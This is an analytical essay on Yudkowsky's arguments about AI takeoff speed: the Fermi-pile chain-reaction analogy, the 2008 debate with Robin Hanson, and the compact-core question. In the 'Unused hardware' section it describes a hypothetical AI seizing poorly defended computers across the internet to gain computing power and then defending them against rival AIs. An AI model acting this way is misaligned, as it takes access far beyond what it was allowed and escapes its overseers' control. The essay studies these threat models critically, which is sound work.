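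Yudkowsky came closest to addressing speed in two comparisons. He likened improvement to climbing a ladder, where the issue is whether each rung reveals enough opportunities to reach the next, and to a row of dominoes, where a small push may knock over one, a few or all of them, depending on how they stand. The comparisons explain why the effect of a single improvement is a poor guide to the total, but not how far one improvement would lead to others in an actual program.

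In the 2002 draft, Yudkowsky wrote that "we have no idea" where the point of open-ended self-improvement lies, or how fast progress would be after it. The 2007 chapter repeats the statement, and neither version gives a forecast in hours, weeks or years. Less than a year before the draft, in *Creating Friendly AI*, he had called an ultrarapid takeoff the most likely scenario and written of days or hours.

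The two positions are compatible, because he mentioned his ignorance to caution against assuming there was plenty of time. He introduced the passage by reversing the usual meaning of "conservative" and asking how soon things could happen, as he had done for the designer of safeguards in 2001. He added that the point might be lower than people think, because evolution produced general intelligence without having any, and in theory a self-improving system might do the same. He found this disturbing, since he could see no way to give such a system moral values that humans would recognise. He still recommended aiming for general intelligence first.

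The durations given in the book concern the time before anyone builds a general intelligence. Goertzel and Pennachin reported that the serious estimates they had heard from scientists who believed it possible ranged from five to ten years up to centuries. Yudkowsky gave no estimate. At the end of the part on seed AI he wrote that, whether recursively self-improving minds took "fifty years or fifty thousand" to build, he would not have written about them if he had thought them inherently bad. He wanted to build them because he believed that civilisation would benefit from more than human intelligence and would soon need it to survive. In the conclusion he said he would try to build a mind as soon as the Institute could find the money.

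## The chain-reaction argument and the debate with Robin Hanson, 2008

Yudkowsky gave no estimate of speed in *Levels*, but he returned to the subject four years later in "Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk". In a draft dated 31 August 2006, he thanked Hanson, among others, for comments (Yudkowsky, 2006). Bostrom and Cirkovic (2008) published the chapter in *Global Catastrophic Risks*. Most of it explains why people overestimate their understanding of AI and how they could build a harmful AI by mistake. In a section of about five pages, Yudkowsky argued that an AI might become more intelligent "extremely fast".

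### Fermi's pile

Sceptics pointed out that AI research had always been slow. Yudkowsky answered with a story from physics, taken mainly from Richard Rhodes's history of the atomic bomb. In 1933 Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, called the idea of getting power from atoms "moonshine". At the time, physicists needed weeks of work to split a handful of nuclei. Nine years later, Enrico Fermi and his team at the University of Chicago started the first self-sustaining nuclear chain reaction.

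Their reactor was a pile of graphite and uranium. When a uranium nucleus splits, it releases neutrons. Some of them split other nuclei, and the rest escape or are absorbed by other material. The multiplication factor, *k*, is the average number of neutrons from one fission that cause another fission. The team raised *k* by adding layers to the pile and lowered it by pushing in control rods, wooden strips covered with cadmium, which absorbs neutrons. Fermi calculated that *k* would reach 1 between the fifty-sixth and fifty-seventh layers.

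When *k* is below 1, each generation of fissions is smaller than the last, and one fission starts a chain that averages 1/(1 − *k*) fissions in all. The average is two fissions at 0.5, ten at 0.9, a hundred at 0.99 and about 1,670 at 0.9994. At 1 or above, the total has no limit because the generations no longer shrink. At 1.0006, each generation is 0.06 per cent larger than the last, so the reaction doubles after about 1,155 generations, the same number it takes to halve at 0.9994.

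Fermi's team saw both kinds of behaviour on 2 December 1942. They drew out the last control rod a little at a time. Each time, the radiation rose and then levelled off, because a pile with *k* below 1 multiplies the few stray neutrons always present by a fixed amount. Fermi pointed to the place on the chart where the pen would stop. At 3.25 in the afternoon he ordered the rod out by another twelve inches and said that this time the trace would not level off. The reaction doubled every two minutes and grew about 16,000-fold in the 28 minutes he let it run.

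Yudkowsky gave *k* for this reaction as 1.0006. The American government's account of the bomb project, *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, has the same figure for the pile with all its neutron absorbers removed.

The pile was controllable at this level only because some neutrons arrive late. Every 100 fissions release 242 neutrons within about a ten-thousandth of a second, and another 1.58 after ten seconds on average. The late neutrons raise the average time between generations to roughly a tenth of a second, so 1,200 generations take two minutes. Yudkowsky noted that if the pile had reached 1.0006 on the early neutrons alone, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second.

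### What would correspond to *k* in an AI

In Yudkowsky's comparison, a fission corresponds to an improvement that the AI makes to itself, and *k* to the average number of further improvements that each one triggers. He wrote that there is a huge difference between a *k* of 0.9994 and a *k* of 1.0006. Fermi's team had added material steadily, and nothing dramatic happened until they crossed the threshold. Programmers could likewise improve an AI steadily and see it repeatedly run out of further improvements to make, until at some point it no longer did.

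He also distinguished the speed of AI research from the speed of an AI. Physicists needed years to build the first nuclear pile, but once they had built it, events followed the timescale of nuclear reactions. He expected events to speed up similarly once an AI was built, because transistors work much faster than neurons.

The reactor shows that steady work can produce a sudden change, but how sudden depends on the generation time as well as *k*. The reaction in Fermi's pile doubled in two minutes. Without the delayed neutrons, the generation time would have been shorter, and the reaction would have doubled more than a thousand times faster at the same *k*. An AI's generation time is the time it takes to think of a change, write it and test it. The table shows how long the number of improvements per generation would take to double.

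| Time per generation | *k* = 1.0006 | *k* = 1.1 | *k* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tenth of a second (Fermi's pile) | 2 minutes | 0.7 seconds | 0.1 seconds |
| One hour | 48 days | 7 hours | 1 hour |
| One week | 22 years | 7 weeks | 1 week |
| One month | 96 years | 7 months | 1 month |

Fast transistors shorten a generation only if thinking takes up most of it. The 2013 LessWrong post *Why AI may not foom* similarly argues that the reactor offers little insight into how quickly an AI might improve itself.

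Counting improvements is also harder than counting neutrons. Neutrons are interchangeable, but each of an AI's improvements might trigger one more that was only half as useful. Then *k* would be exactly 1, but the total gain would stay small. A physicist can also treat *k* as nearly constant during a short run, because 28 minutes at low power uses up hardly any uranium. An AI would use up its easiest improvements but also become better at finding others, so its *k* could fall or rise.

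*The Tale of Chicago Pile-1*, a later retelling on the website of a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, considers what would have happened if some unknown effect had raised *k* from 1.0006 to 1.02 as the neutrons multiplied 16,000-fold. The pile would have reacted too fast for anyone to stop it, and a calculation that was right at the start would have been wrong half an hour later. An unknown effect could also have lowered *k* and ended the reaction, and nobody knows which kind of effect is more likely for an AI.

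### The chapter's other reasons for a leap

Besides self-improvement, Yudkowsky also used human evolution to argue that an AI's effective intelligence might jump, even while human programmers were still doing all the work. Natural selection had acted on our ancestors at a more or less steady rate for millions of years, yet in the last few tens of thousands of years they went "from caves to skyscrapers in the blink of an evolutionary eye", without their brains suddenly becoming a hundred times larger.

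He also repeated his point from *Levels* that a promising prototype might attract funding for a much larger computer. He doubted that a thousand times as much computing power would make the AI anywhere near a thousand times as intelligent, but added that such a doubt is unreliable when nobody can do the calculation.

Yudkowsky also suggested that a jump might be partly an illusion. People place a village idiot and Einstein at opposite ends of the scale of intelligence, but the two are almost at the same point on a scale that includes mice and chimpanzees. An AI that rose steadily past the mouse and the chimpanzee would look merely stupid until it crossed the whole human range in about a month. Yudkowsky did not find this scenario plausible, because he did not expect a self-improving AI to rise steadily, but that month is the only duration he gave for a leap in this discussion.

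Yudkowsky then asked the reader to grant, for the sake of argument, that an AI could make a sudden large leap, which he also thought probable. He concluded that work on Friendliness must come before general AI, because that work would take years and there might be no warning. This conclusion, like the planning argument of 2001, requires only that a leap be possible. In his closing pages he compared an intelligence explosion to a pen balanced on its tip, which falls faster the further it tilts. He conceded that his argument based on this image had holes "as logic". The image suggests that an unstable process will not stay where it is, but a pen may take a long time to start falling.

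### Cascades, cycles and insight

Hanson and Yudkowsky debated on *Overcoming Bias*, a blog to which both contributed. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts. Yudkowsky used "foom", an imitation of the sound of something igniting, to describe an AI suddenly becoming vastly more capable. Hanson began on 12 November with the example of an imaginary company, and Yudkowsky built up his case in a series of posts.

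In *Cascades, Cycles, Insight*, posted on 24 November, Yudkowsky described three ways in which steady effort can produce uneven results. In a cascade, one development makes another possible. He guessed that our ancestors became better at modelling one another, which led to better models of themselves, then to language, then to politics and selection for outwitting rivals. He added "or something", because the fossil record does not show the order. In his account, farming led to regular trade, then to records of debt, then to writing. He called such progress falling up the stairs, since a fall up one stair makes the next fall more likely. He admitted that he had "a sample size of one" for the cascade that produced human intelligence.

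Yudkowsky described a cycle as a cascade in which the same thing happens repeatedly, and he retold the story of Fermi's pile as an example. He now qualified his comparison of the pile to AI, because an AI cannot apply the same improvement to the same line of code twice and so would not grow at a smooth, calculable rate. But if improvements triggered others with some regularity, an observer could "blur your eyes a bit" and ask what the average multiplication factor was.

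An insight is knowledge that makes a range of problems easier to solve, as Newton's calculus did. Yudkowsky imagined creatures that evolve the ability to add 5 to a number, then the ability to add 6 to odd numbers, and so on. Eventually these special cases cover almost everything they meet, so learning general addition would no longer give them any advantage. A person who understands addition can handle all the cases. He expected an AI's progress to jump when it became able to do AI theory, because it could then have insights about its own design.

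Some readers thought the reactor story counted against Yudkowsky. Fermi had a tested theory and used it to predict which layer of the pile would make the reaction self-sustaining. One reader wrote that Hanson resembled Fermi more, since he had a theory and a prediction, while Yudkowsky only warned that theories can fail. Another replied that Hanson's theory was a rough line through a few historical events, far looser than Fermi's, but agreed that Yudkowsky had not yet produced a model that anyone could use to put numbers on his forecast.

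Yudkowsky had written that economists treat new ideas as coming from outside their models, and he invited correction. Hanson pointed him to the literature on endogenous growth, in which economists model innovation as a product of the economy itself, and in particular to a 1998 paper by Martin Weitzman on new ideas as combinations of old ones. Yudkowsky withdrew the remark. Hanson thought these models were "at least as well thought out and disciplined in contact with reality" as Yudkowsky's theories, though he did not claim they were as precise as nuclear physics.

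### A loop that feeds itself

Yudkowsky set out his main argument in "Recursive Self-Improvement" on 1 December and continued it the next day in "Hard Takeoff". He illustrated it with bonds. An investor who holds one bond and spends the interest receives the same amount each year, so the total received by time *t* is

y = m × t.

An investor who uses the interest to buy more bonds earns interest on a growing sum. The rate of growth now depends on the amount already there,

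dy/dt = m × y,

and the solution is exponential growth, y = e^(mt). At 10 per cent a year, $100 earns another $100 in ten years if the investor spends the interest, and about $159 if the investor reinvests it.

He applied this to his two examples of weak self-improvement from *Levels*. Natural selection had improved hominid brains at a rate that looked roughly linear or accelerating, and human brains had then increased knowledge at a roughly exponential rate or faster. An AI that rewrote its own methods of thinking would be strongly self-improving.

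He therefore expected an AI's growth curve to look different from both. If computer power already grows exponentially with unchanging human researchers, he wrote, "it would be really odd if it stayed exponential" once the improving computers did the research. He mentioned the equation dy/dt = e^y, whose solution, starting from zero, reaches infinity at t = 1. He said he did not mean the equation literally, and that hardware was in some ways the least interesting part of the process.

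The argument still assumes that the AI's ability keeps up with the growing difficulty of improvement. Knowledge grew exponentially while the population also grew, became better educated and acquired better instruments, so people were already feeding some of their gains back into research. It is therefore uncertain how much of the historical rate was due to unchanging brains, and so how much faster progress should be when the brains improve too.

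### The evidence from hominid brains

Hanson could object that improvements to a mind might become harder so quickly that the loop of self-improvement would die out. Yudkowsky replied by again citing the sixfold growth in prefrontal capacity over five million years, which he had discussed in *Levels*. That growth had not slowed to a crawl as brains approached the modern size.

Yudkowsky was arguing against logarithmic returns, in which each equal step in ability needs several times as much computing power as the one before. Simple search programs, such as chess programs, behave like this. Michael Vassar, a commenter, had observed that human players seem to gain steadily in rank with steady study, while a program needs exponentially more search for the same gains. Yudkowsky's explanation was that Deep Blue searched through raw positions while Kasparov used the regularities he had learned.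 If minds improved only logarithmically, our ancestors might have needed brains thousands of times larger to become human, rather than brains a few times larger with better wiring.

The evidence is good against a barrier to further gains in intelligence between the chimpanzee and human levels, but it is a weaker guide to what happens beyond them, because the record ends with humans. Yudkowsky accepted that the comparison was "always fraught". He suggested that a human might have little more raw thinking power than a chimpanzee but use it in more areas with less waste, in which case another sixfold increase might not produce a superhuman mind. Brain size and wiring also changed together, so the record does not show what either would have achieved alone. In 2013, he presented the same growth in *New report* as evidence that larger brains had become increasingly worth the biological resources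 they required, presumably because evolution had improved their wiring.

Yudkowsky also put the DNA that humans share with chimpanzees at about 95 per cent, and noted that human artefacts became much more sophisticated a few tens of thousands of years ago. He thought this "lightly" suggested a threshold at which a few last changes turn a fairly good mind into an enormously more powerful one. But he acknowledged that a few million years is enough time for a good deal of complex adaptation, so the difference could be the sum of many changes. He also wrote that the analogy might not apply at all to AIs that programmers build.

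### The soft-takeoff keyhole

Yudkowsky concluded that a process feeding back on itself should either peter out quickly or explode. A soft takeoff would need "an exactly right law of diminishing returns". Progress would stall if improvements became harder slightly too quickly, and run away if they did not become harder quickly enough. For a smooth rise over decades, irregularities in the law would also have to cancel out the effects of new hardware and of the AI's new insights. He called the narrow range that would allow this a "keyhole".

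Astronomers also use "keyhole" for a small region of space near the Earth where the Earth's gravity bends a passing asteroid's path so that the asteroid hits on a later approach. Yudkowsky had the asteroid Apophis in mind. Phil, a commenter, had objected that Yudkowsky could not say both that mathematics was unable to predict the course of a takeoff and that six months was unlikely. Yudkowsky replied that predicting exactly where Apophis will go is a different problem from estimating the size of the keyhole. He argued that an AI would be either so slow that it seemed stuck or so fast that people could not follow it, and wrote that "the AI will not hit the human timescale keyhole".

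The reply is logically sound, because an astronomer can know that a region is small without knowing the asteroid's exact path. But astronomers can calculate the size of the region from the law of gravity, and Yudkowsky had no corresponding law for improvements to a mind.

Yudkowsky's own equation does not contain a narrow keyhole either. As another commenter pointed out, *m* can have any value, and no particular value separates slow growth from fast growth. Bonds reinvested at 5 per cent a year feed their own growth, yet they double in about fourteen years, neither petering out nor exploding. Yudkowsky needed the further claim that *m* would not stay constant in an AI, because an AI that became better at improving itself would keep changing its own rate of return. That is plausible, but an AI could still grow moderately for years while *m* rose from a very low value.

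Phil raised this possibility too. He wrote that people would do all the early work on the AI, perhaps for many years, and that even a very intelligent AI would depend for a time on the human economy to make its parts. He accepted that events would eventually happen too fast for humans, but he had doubts about "the first year or decade".

### Unused hardware

Yudkowsky thought an AI might also speed up suddenly by gaining much more computing power. In "Hard Takeoff" he imagined a moderately capable AI on a thousand processors that is still improving but calculates that the changes it has in mind will take fifty years. It then studies the software of operating systems and internet routers and takes over all the poorly defended computers on the internet. He thought this might need only fairly simple reasoning about millions of bytes of code. The AI could also earn money and rent computers legally.

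In Yudkowsky's own example, the AI now has 10,000 times as much computing power but is so inefficient that it works only ten times as fast, which he called "quite a speedup". The fifty years become five. To reduce them to one week, the AI would have to work about 2,600 times as fast, so new hardware at this rate of return does not produce a hard takeoff on its own.

He expected the rest to come from the loop. Every later improvement to the code would run on 10,000 times as much hardware, so it would have more effect and be more likely to lead to others. He compared this to adding uranium to a nuclear pile. The reaction stays the same, but each neutron passes through more uranium and is more likely to hit a nucleus, so *k* rises above 1. An AI that had been improving slowly could cross its threshold without first becoming smarter. He excluded programs that were simply stupid, and wrote that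 he would not fear Cyc on a computer the size of the Moon.

A surplus of this kind, which later writers call a hardware overhang, could also exist in the speed of single processors. In *Levels* Yudkowsky had claimed the advantage of fast chips over slow neurons mainly for routine thinking. He now suspected that the brain does so much in parallel largely to make up for its slowness. If so, a well-designed AI running on a computer with less total power than a brain might still think much faster than a person. A commenter replied that Yudkowsky had misunderstood the brain, and that its parallel work does much more than compensate for slowness. Nobody could test either view, because no program thought like a person.

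Yudkowsky contrasted hominid brains, which grew about fivefold in five million years, with a successful AI, which might spread to five thousand times as much hardware in five minutes. The contrast applies to AIs that can use the extra machines as soon as they get them. A program whose parts must exchange data constantly would gain much less from scattered home computers than from the same processors in one building.

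He placed the largest jump later, at the point where the AI could do AI theory as human researchers do. His test was whether it could rewrite *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, the standard textbook. Phil observed that if the explosion required this, people might have years or decades of warning.

### "Weeks or hours"

The best-known statement of the forecast is in "Recursive Self-Improvement", where Yudkowsky wrote that he expected a fast, local increase in an AI's capability, with "fast" meaning "weeks or hours rather than years or decades". He expected the AI to end up far more intelligent than anything else in the world and able to quickly produce technology that would take people decades, probably including molecular nanotechnology. "Weeks or hours to superintelligence" had appeared in the planning table of 2001 as the cautious assumption for a safety designer, and in 2008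 he used almost the same words for what he thought likely.

He did not calculate the figure. In "Hard Takeoff", the next day, he wrote that he did not believe anyone could do the mathematics to predict the course of a hard takeoff. Real events would include jumps, bottlenecks and windfalls, and the loop would amplify even small irregularities. He therefore made only qualitative predictions. He argued in these posts that speeds between stagnation and explosion are unlikely, a claim compatible with an explosion that lasts a minute or one that lasts three months.

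A week later, on 9 December, he came closest to deriving a duration, in *Disjunctions, Antipredictions, Etc*. He used "antiprediction" for a claim that sounds startling but only expresses ignorance, such as the claim that a particular lottery ticket will not win. He applied this to the idea of an AI going from below human ability to above it in less than a week. He argued that the durations that matter to human beings have no special place on a scale that runs from the shortest time in physics to the age of the universe. An AI running on processors that perform two billion steps a second would probably need fewer than 10^15 steps in sequence or more than 10^19, because the range between is narrow. At that speed, 10^15 steps take about six days and 10^19 about 160 years. He added that if the first AI needed more than a century, a faster one would overtake it.

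The result depends on the range of durations one considers possible. The range from the shortest time in physics to the age of the universe spans about sixty factors of ten, and the gap between a week and a century covers fewer than four of them. But no program could redesign itself in the time light takes to cross an atom. If the plausible range runs from an hour to a thousand years, it spans about seven factors of ten, and the gap between a week and a century covers more than half of them. On the same assumption of ignorance, an intermediate takeoff is then slightly more likely than not.

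DanielLC, one of the LessWrong readers who went through the old posts again in 2012, accepted "less than a week or more than a century" as an antiprediction, but thought that "less than a week" needed some evidence of its own (in the discussion under MinibearRex (2012), in *[SEQ RERUN] Disjunctions, Antipredictions, Etc*). Yudkowsky's remark about a faster AI overtaking a slow one is meant to supply that evidence, but in it he assumes that some fast design exists and that somebody finds it, which is a large part of what he had to show.

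### Hanson on speed

Hanson's imaginary company, UberTool, owns tools useful for improving one another. It plans to keep its improvements secret, make them in a rapid burst and emerge with costs so low that it can dominate most industries. Hanson asked what it would take to convince an investor. He wrote that tools had helped to improve other tools throughout history, but that favourable "storms" of mutual improvement usually ran out quickly, and that no more than three had substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy.

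Hanson's historical argument allows for very fast growth. He was particularly interested in farming because growth rates rose about a hundredfold when it arrived. If another change had the same effect, an economy that now doubles in about fifteen years would double in about eight weeks. He doubted that such a change was likely to begin with one small team's program, and that the program could keep the gains to itself.

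Near the end of the debate, Hanson asked what Yudkowsky's core argument was. He understood it to be that one AI would grow within about a week from being unimportant to being able to take over the world. He guessed that this meant some sixty doublings of its capability, or about one every three hours. He wrote that many things in an economy speed one another up, and that together they usually produce steady exponential growth with rare jumps to a faster rate. Someone who picks two of them and leaves out diminishing returns, he argued, can always get a curve that goes to infinity. He also said he had not managed to understand the argument from chimpanzee and human brains.

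Yudkowsky thought Hanson had chosen the wrong events to compare with AI. He commented that "farming" set too low a standard, and preferred the first appearance of life and of human minds. In *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* he doubted that a hundred times as many farmers produced a hundred times as much useful thought, and gave more weight to writing and to people who could spend their lives on one subject. Hanson answered that writing was part of the changes that followed farming, but was historically implausible as the main cause of the higher growth rate.

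Vassar objected that the population figures behind the hundredfold jump were nearly worthless. Experts had until recently estimated the population of the Americas before Columbus at a few million, and now estimated it at between 10 and 100 million. Hanson replied that a threefold error would hardly matter to a hundredfold change. He was right about the size of the jump, but there had been too few jumps for even perfect figures to show what the next one would be like.

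### Hanson on locality

The speed of a takeoff affects its locality, meaning whether one project could leave all the others behind. If two AI projects double their ability every two years, a three-month lead makes one about 9 per cent better than the other. If they double every week, the same lead makes it about 8,000 times better. A short takeoff would therefore favour a single winner, unless the others could copy its improvements. Even with weekly doubling, a leader whose improvements were copied within a week would never be more than twice as good as the others.

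Hanson thought copying was the normal case. His example was Douglas Engelbart, who understood by 1962 that computers could help to improve the tools people use to improve computers. Engelbart led a skilled team, and in 1968 he demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing to a thousand computer professionals. No group was better placed to set off a burst of self-improving tools, but Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and his team broke up. Hanson doubted that a visit to the future to see modern tools would have helped Engelbart much, because tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few large ones, and these usually come from a big community of makers and users. Similarly, he thought an AI would need a lot of accumulated knowledge more than a clever architecture.

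Hanson also listed factors that determine how far the best competitor gets ahead of the rest. The gap grows if quality depends on a few crucial choices, if earlier wins make later ones easier, or if the first to arrive can easily seize a valuable resource. It shrinks if competitors buy from one another, use the same standards or find out what the others are doing. The first forms of life seem to have eliminated every rival on Earth, whereas farming and industry spread with much less inequality between winners and losers. He attributed the difference mainly to information becoming much easier to copy.

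Yudkowsky agreed with every factor on the list once Hanson had reworded a sentence about "friendliness", then added several of his own. One was "recursivity", meaning how quickly a competitor can use its output to compete better. Another was the difference in design between competitors, since an improvement to one AI may be useless to an AI with a different architecture. He also pointed out that Engelbart was willing to share the mouse with fellow scientists, whereas AI projects with opposed values would be less willing to share. He added that an AI that captured the internet's unprotected computers could defend them against other AIs.

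Yudkowsky put most weight on recursivity and on cumulative advantage, in which the winners of one round start the next one ahead. He thought these explained why human brains had taken over the world and Engelbart had not, because better software did not make Engelbart's team more intelligent. Hanson was not sure he understood recursivity, and he saw no reason why AIs should have a greater cumulative advantage than human teams with tools.

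Yudkowsky's other answer concerned the community of makers and users. He argued that a thousand scientists who read each other's papers are not equivalent to one scientist who has read all the papers and can connect their contents directly. A single AI might therefore produce by itself the thousands of small insights that Hanson expected from a whole industry. If true, this would weaken the analogy with Engelbart. Nobody knew whether one large mind would have this advantage, or how many of the small insights come from using a tool in places where its maker has never been.

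### Whether an untested theory can be trusted

In "Test Near, Apply Far", published on 3 December, Hanson made his most general objection, which was about method. He wrote that new concepts and theories are very easy to invent, so people should trust them on unfamiliar subjects only after they have proved useful on familiar ones, where there is plenty of evidence. Economists had applied their ideas about growth and competition to many industries, whereas Yudkowsky's ideas about optimisation and recursion had no such record, and he was applying them to an event that had never happened.

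Yudkowsky answered that a concept can fit all the data and still fail when conditions change, and that several incompatible concepts may fit the same data equally well. He thought Hanson's growth rates had this problem, since they all come from a world in which human brains did the thinking. In *Disjunctions, Antipredictions, Etc* he wrote that he would gladly have used statistics from a hundred planets in roughly our situation if he had them. Without such data he relied on reasoning about causes, which he called the "Weak Inside View". He also tried to imagine several specific possibilities, though he conceded that this can mislead too.

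Hanson's evidence from economic history cannot rule out an AI that breaks historical patterns, because that history contains no case of a mind that redesigns itself. Nobody has measured the quantities in Yudkowsky's reasoning about such a mind, so it cannot support a forecast of hours or weeks. The two agreed on most of the factors that would decide the matter, but disagreed about how quickly an AI's gains would feed back into its own abilities, how quickly they would leak to rivals, and which would happen faster.

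Yudkowsky and Hanson debated the question again in person in 2011 without settling it. Yudkowsky returned to it in 2013, when he proposed that researchers formally work out the returns on cognitive reinvestment.

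## Does general intelligence rest on a compact core?

On 7 December 2008, near the end of the debate, Hanson wrote that he suspected the disagreement depended on how powerful architecture is in AI and how quickly people can find insights about it. Architecture is the general design of a mind, and content is the knowledge and skill it stores. If general ability comes from a small amount of design, one team might discover that design and get far ahead of the others, but if it comes mostly from content, every team has to gather a great deal of content before its AI can do much.

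The idea that a little design does most of the work is the compact-core claim. People use it to mean three different things:

- One principle: a single process or law underlies all of intelligence, as gravity underlies the motions of the planets.
- A short design: the instructions for building a general intelligence would fill a fairly small file, however many principles they contain.
- Few insights: a small number of discoveries separate a feeble system from a powerful one.

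A single principle could still take a long time to exploit. Newton published his law of gravity in 1687, and nobody put a satellite into orbit until 1957. A short design may also be very hard to find. A string of 100 bits is less than thirteen bytes long, but a computer trying a billion such strings a second would need about forty trillion years to try them all.

Only the claim that few insights are needed gives a reason to expect a sudden jump, and only if the system is nearly useless until the last insight is in place, as an arch cannot stand without its keystone. If each insight instead makes the system twice as good and researchers find one every year, the system improves steadily.

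### "Physics envy"

In the 2002 draft of *Levels*, Yudkowsky rejected the idea that intelligence rests on one principle. He thought AI researchers had spent most of fifty years looking for something like the unifying equations of physics. "Simplicity is the grail of physics, not AI," he wrote. He argued that physicists win Nobel Prizes for discovering an unknown bottom layer of the world, but the bottom layer of an AI is already known to be ones and zeroes. He compared this to knowing that a bicycle consists of atoms, which does not tell anyone which atoms to put where. He also disputed the early claim that neural networks had the same parallel architecture as the human brain, writing that they had at most that of an earthworm's brain.

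His reason for expecting many principles came from biology. He quoted the evolutionary psychologists Leda Cosmides and John Tooby, who wrote that evolution does not tend to favour simple, general principles, so studying an organism is more like reverse engineering than physics. He also argued from genetics that all healthy people share almost all the machinery of the mind and differ only by slight adjustments to it. If an eye needed five parts, and the gene for each part occurred independently in 20 per cent of people, only one person in 3,125 would have a working eye. Selection can build a system of interdependent parts only if nearly everybody already has the other parts.

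Yudkowsky concluded in 2002 that AI researchers had to account for everything that separates a human from an amoeba. This fits his later scale of intelligence, which puts the village idiot and Einstein at almost the same point. An AI may have a very long way to go to reach the lowest human level but only a short way from there to the highest.

He also thought the search for one principle kept researchers from building on one another's work. Each project tested its own idea and then dropped it. Hardly anyone reused Eurisko's self-modifying heuristics, and as far as he could tell even Lenat did not reuse them in Cyc. He guessed this was because Lenat had not published the code and the design was too complicated to rebuild in an afternoon. Researchers did reuse tools that worked on their own, such as search trees, neural networks and semantic networks, which are diagrams of words joined by labelled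 links. He called these tools generic, because they suit many problems, but not general.

Yudkowsky admitted that he was biased against the idea that intelligence has a single essence. He also avoided presenting his own theory of many cooperating parts as the new key to intelligence, because only the right parts doing the right things would make a mind. The failures he cited are weaker evidence than he suggested, because they show only that particular ideas did not produce general intelligence on the computers of their time. A correct idea might also have failed if it needed a million times more computing power than those computers had.

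He used the 750 megabytes of human DNA only to argue that a working design for a mind exists, and he did not claim that anyone could find it quickly.

### The reply to Eric Baum, 2006

In July 2006 Eric Baum, who had published *What Is Thought?*, wrote to Yudkowsky about *Levels* and agreed that intelligence must have depth and complexity. Yudkowsky replied on 14 July that he had stopped using "complexity" in this way. He now thought that calling intelligence a complex product of neurons explains no more than calling it a magical product of neurons, because neither statement rules anything out. He also thought that if he did not understand something, he should say so instead of calling it rich and deep.

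He had moved from denying that intelligence is simple to admitting that he did not know. He still thought that calling it complex had been "the right mistake to make at the time", because it had led him to study many subjects. The opposite mistake would have been to believe that he knew intelligence was simple. He kept his distinction between weak and strong self-improvement, but would now say only that it should be possible to build some minds that strongly improve themselves.

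Baum believed that creating the software of intelligence was NP-hard, meaning that nobody knows how to do it without a search that grows explosively with the size of the problem. Yudkowsky answered that local improvements to such problems do not add up, because a change in one place breaks something in another. Our ancestors' brains did improve through small local steps, he argued, so finding a better mind cannot have been that hard in the region where evolution was searching.

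Justin Corwin pointed out to Yudkowsky that evolution might have been working near the bottom of the range of possible designs, where easy gains are plentiful, and that progress might get harder higher up. Yudkowsky accepted this, but thought that an AI would then make an enormous leap before progress got hard. His conclusion follows only if progress gets hard well above the human level, and nothing in the history of the brain shows where that happens.

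They also disagreed about what makes people smarter than apes. Baum thought language was enough to explain it, because it lets people pass on ways of thinking and improve them over generations. Yudkowsky granted that much of our mental software might be cultural, since selection can add only about one bit of information to the genome in a generation. But he thought most of the power lay in the brain's inherited machinery, which he called firmware. He gave the example of Kanzi, a bonobo that had picked up some interesting parts of human thinking but could not learn enough to go to college. He compared instructions to levers on a machine. Carving "Try to falsify your theories" on a rock has no effect on the rock, he wrote, but a person who hears the words may learn to think better.

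### What the genome limits

The figure of 750 megabytes comes from the length of the human genome, which has about three billion base pairs. Each pair can take four forms, which is two bits, so the genome holds about six billion bits, or 750 million bytes. This is an upper limit on the information in the sequence. Much of the sequence is repetitive, and less than 2 per cent of it codes for proteins.

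The genome's 750 megabytes are too few to list the brain's connections. If each of the brain's 10^14 synapses stored a single bit, they would hold 12.5 terabytes, about 17,000 times as much. The genome must therefore encode rules by which a brain grows and learns. It is still large compared with what programmers write, since 750 megabytes of source code would run to almost nineteen million lines at forty characters a line. A design of that size could contain thousands of separate principles, so Yudkowsky could cite the figure and still reject a single essence of intelligence in the same paper.

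The count also leaves out some of what a brain needs. DNA works only inside a living cell, which already contains the machinery that turns genes into proteins, and it relies on the proteins' chemistry to make them fold and assemble. The length of a program depends on the machine that runs it, and AI developers start with a computer rather than a cell.

A growing brain also takes information from its surroundings. Yudkowsky reminded Baum that a child who grew up in total darkness would be blind, but he did not conclude that light contains the software of the visual cortex. Genes can leave information in the environment, he wrote, but they still determine what to leave there and how to retrieve it. This view is reasonable, and it implies that the 750 megabytes cover the learning mechanism but leave out most of what it learns. Whoever builds an AI has to supply that part as well, by giving it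 data or letting it explore.

Yudkowsky's figure of one bit per generation implies that selection could have added about 250,000 bits to the human line since *Australopithecus*, assuming five million years and twenty years per generation. That is 31 kilobytes, or some ten pages of print. Yudkowsky did not do this calculation himself. The DNA that humans do not share with chimpanzees is over a thousand times larger, about 37 megabytes if the difference is 5 per cent, as he estimated, but most of it presumably does not affect the brain.

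Someone who thinks general intelligence depends on a few insights could take this as strong support, since ten pages of genetic changes were enough to get from apes to humans who can program. But the changes were small because they built on the brain apes already had, and AI researchers have no such brain to start from. Baum could cite the same number to support his own view. If natural selection made so few changes, people must have acquired much of what distinguishes them from apes by learning from one another.

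### Few insights, 2008

By the time of the debate with Hanson, Yudkowsky's expectations rested heavily on the claim that intelligence depends on a few insights. He compared AI researchers to alchemists, who memorised many recipes for acids and complained that the Philosopher's Stone was hard to make, without knowing that they lacked chemistry. The work became much easier once scientists understood atoms and molecules, and he expected the same to happen with intelligence.

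He listed several proposals for building AI without understanding it. One was to count the operations a brain performs each second, raise enough money for a supercomputer of that speed, and run the best available neural network on it. Others were to wait until the internet became complex enough to think, and to type in common-sense facts until intelligence emerged. He thought their supporters imagined they could hit the problem "with a really big rock". He conceded that two of the methods on his list, copying a brain in detail and evolving an AI on an immense computer, would work in the end.

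Yudkowsky did not claim that everything followed from one principle. He told Hanson that a designer would need Bayes' rule (the rule for revising a belief in light of evidence), diagrams of cause and effect, and elementary logic. He expected a threshold like the one he suspected between chimpanzees and humans, but admitted that it could not literally be a "missing gear", because evolution cannot build a machine around a part that does not exist yet. He suggested that in the last changes to human ancestors, the brain may have become better at controlling itself, or curiosity may have increased. If it was curiosity, he added, AI would show no corresponding jump, since programmers could make an AI curious from the start.

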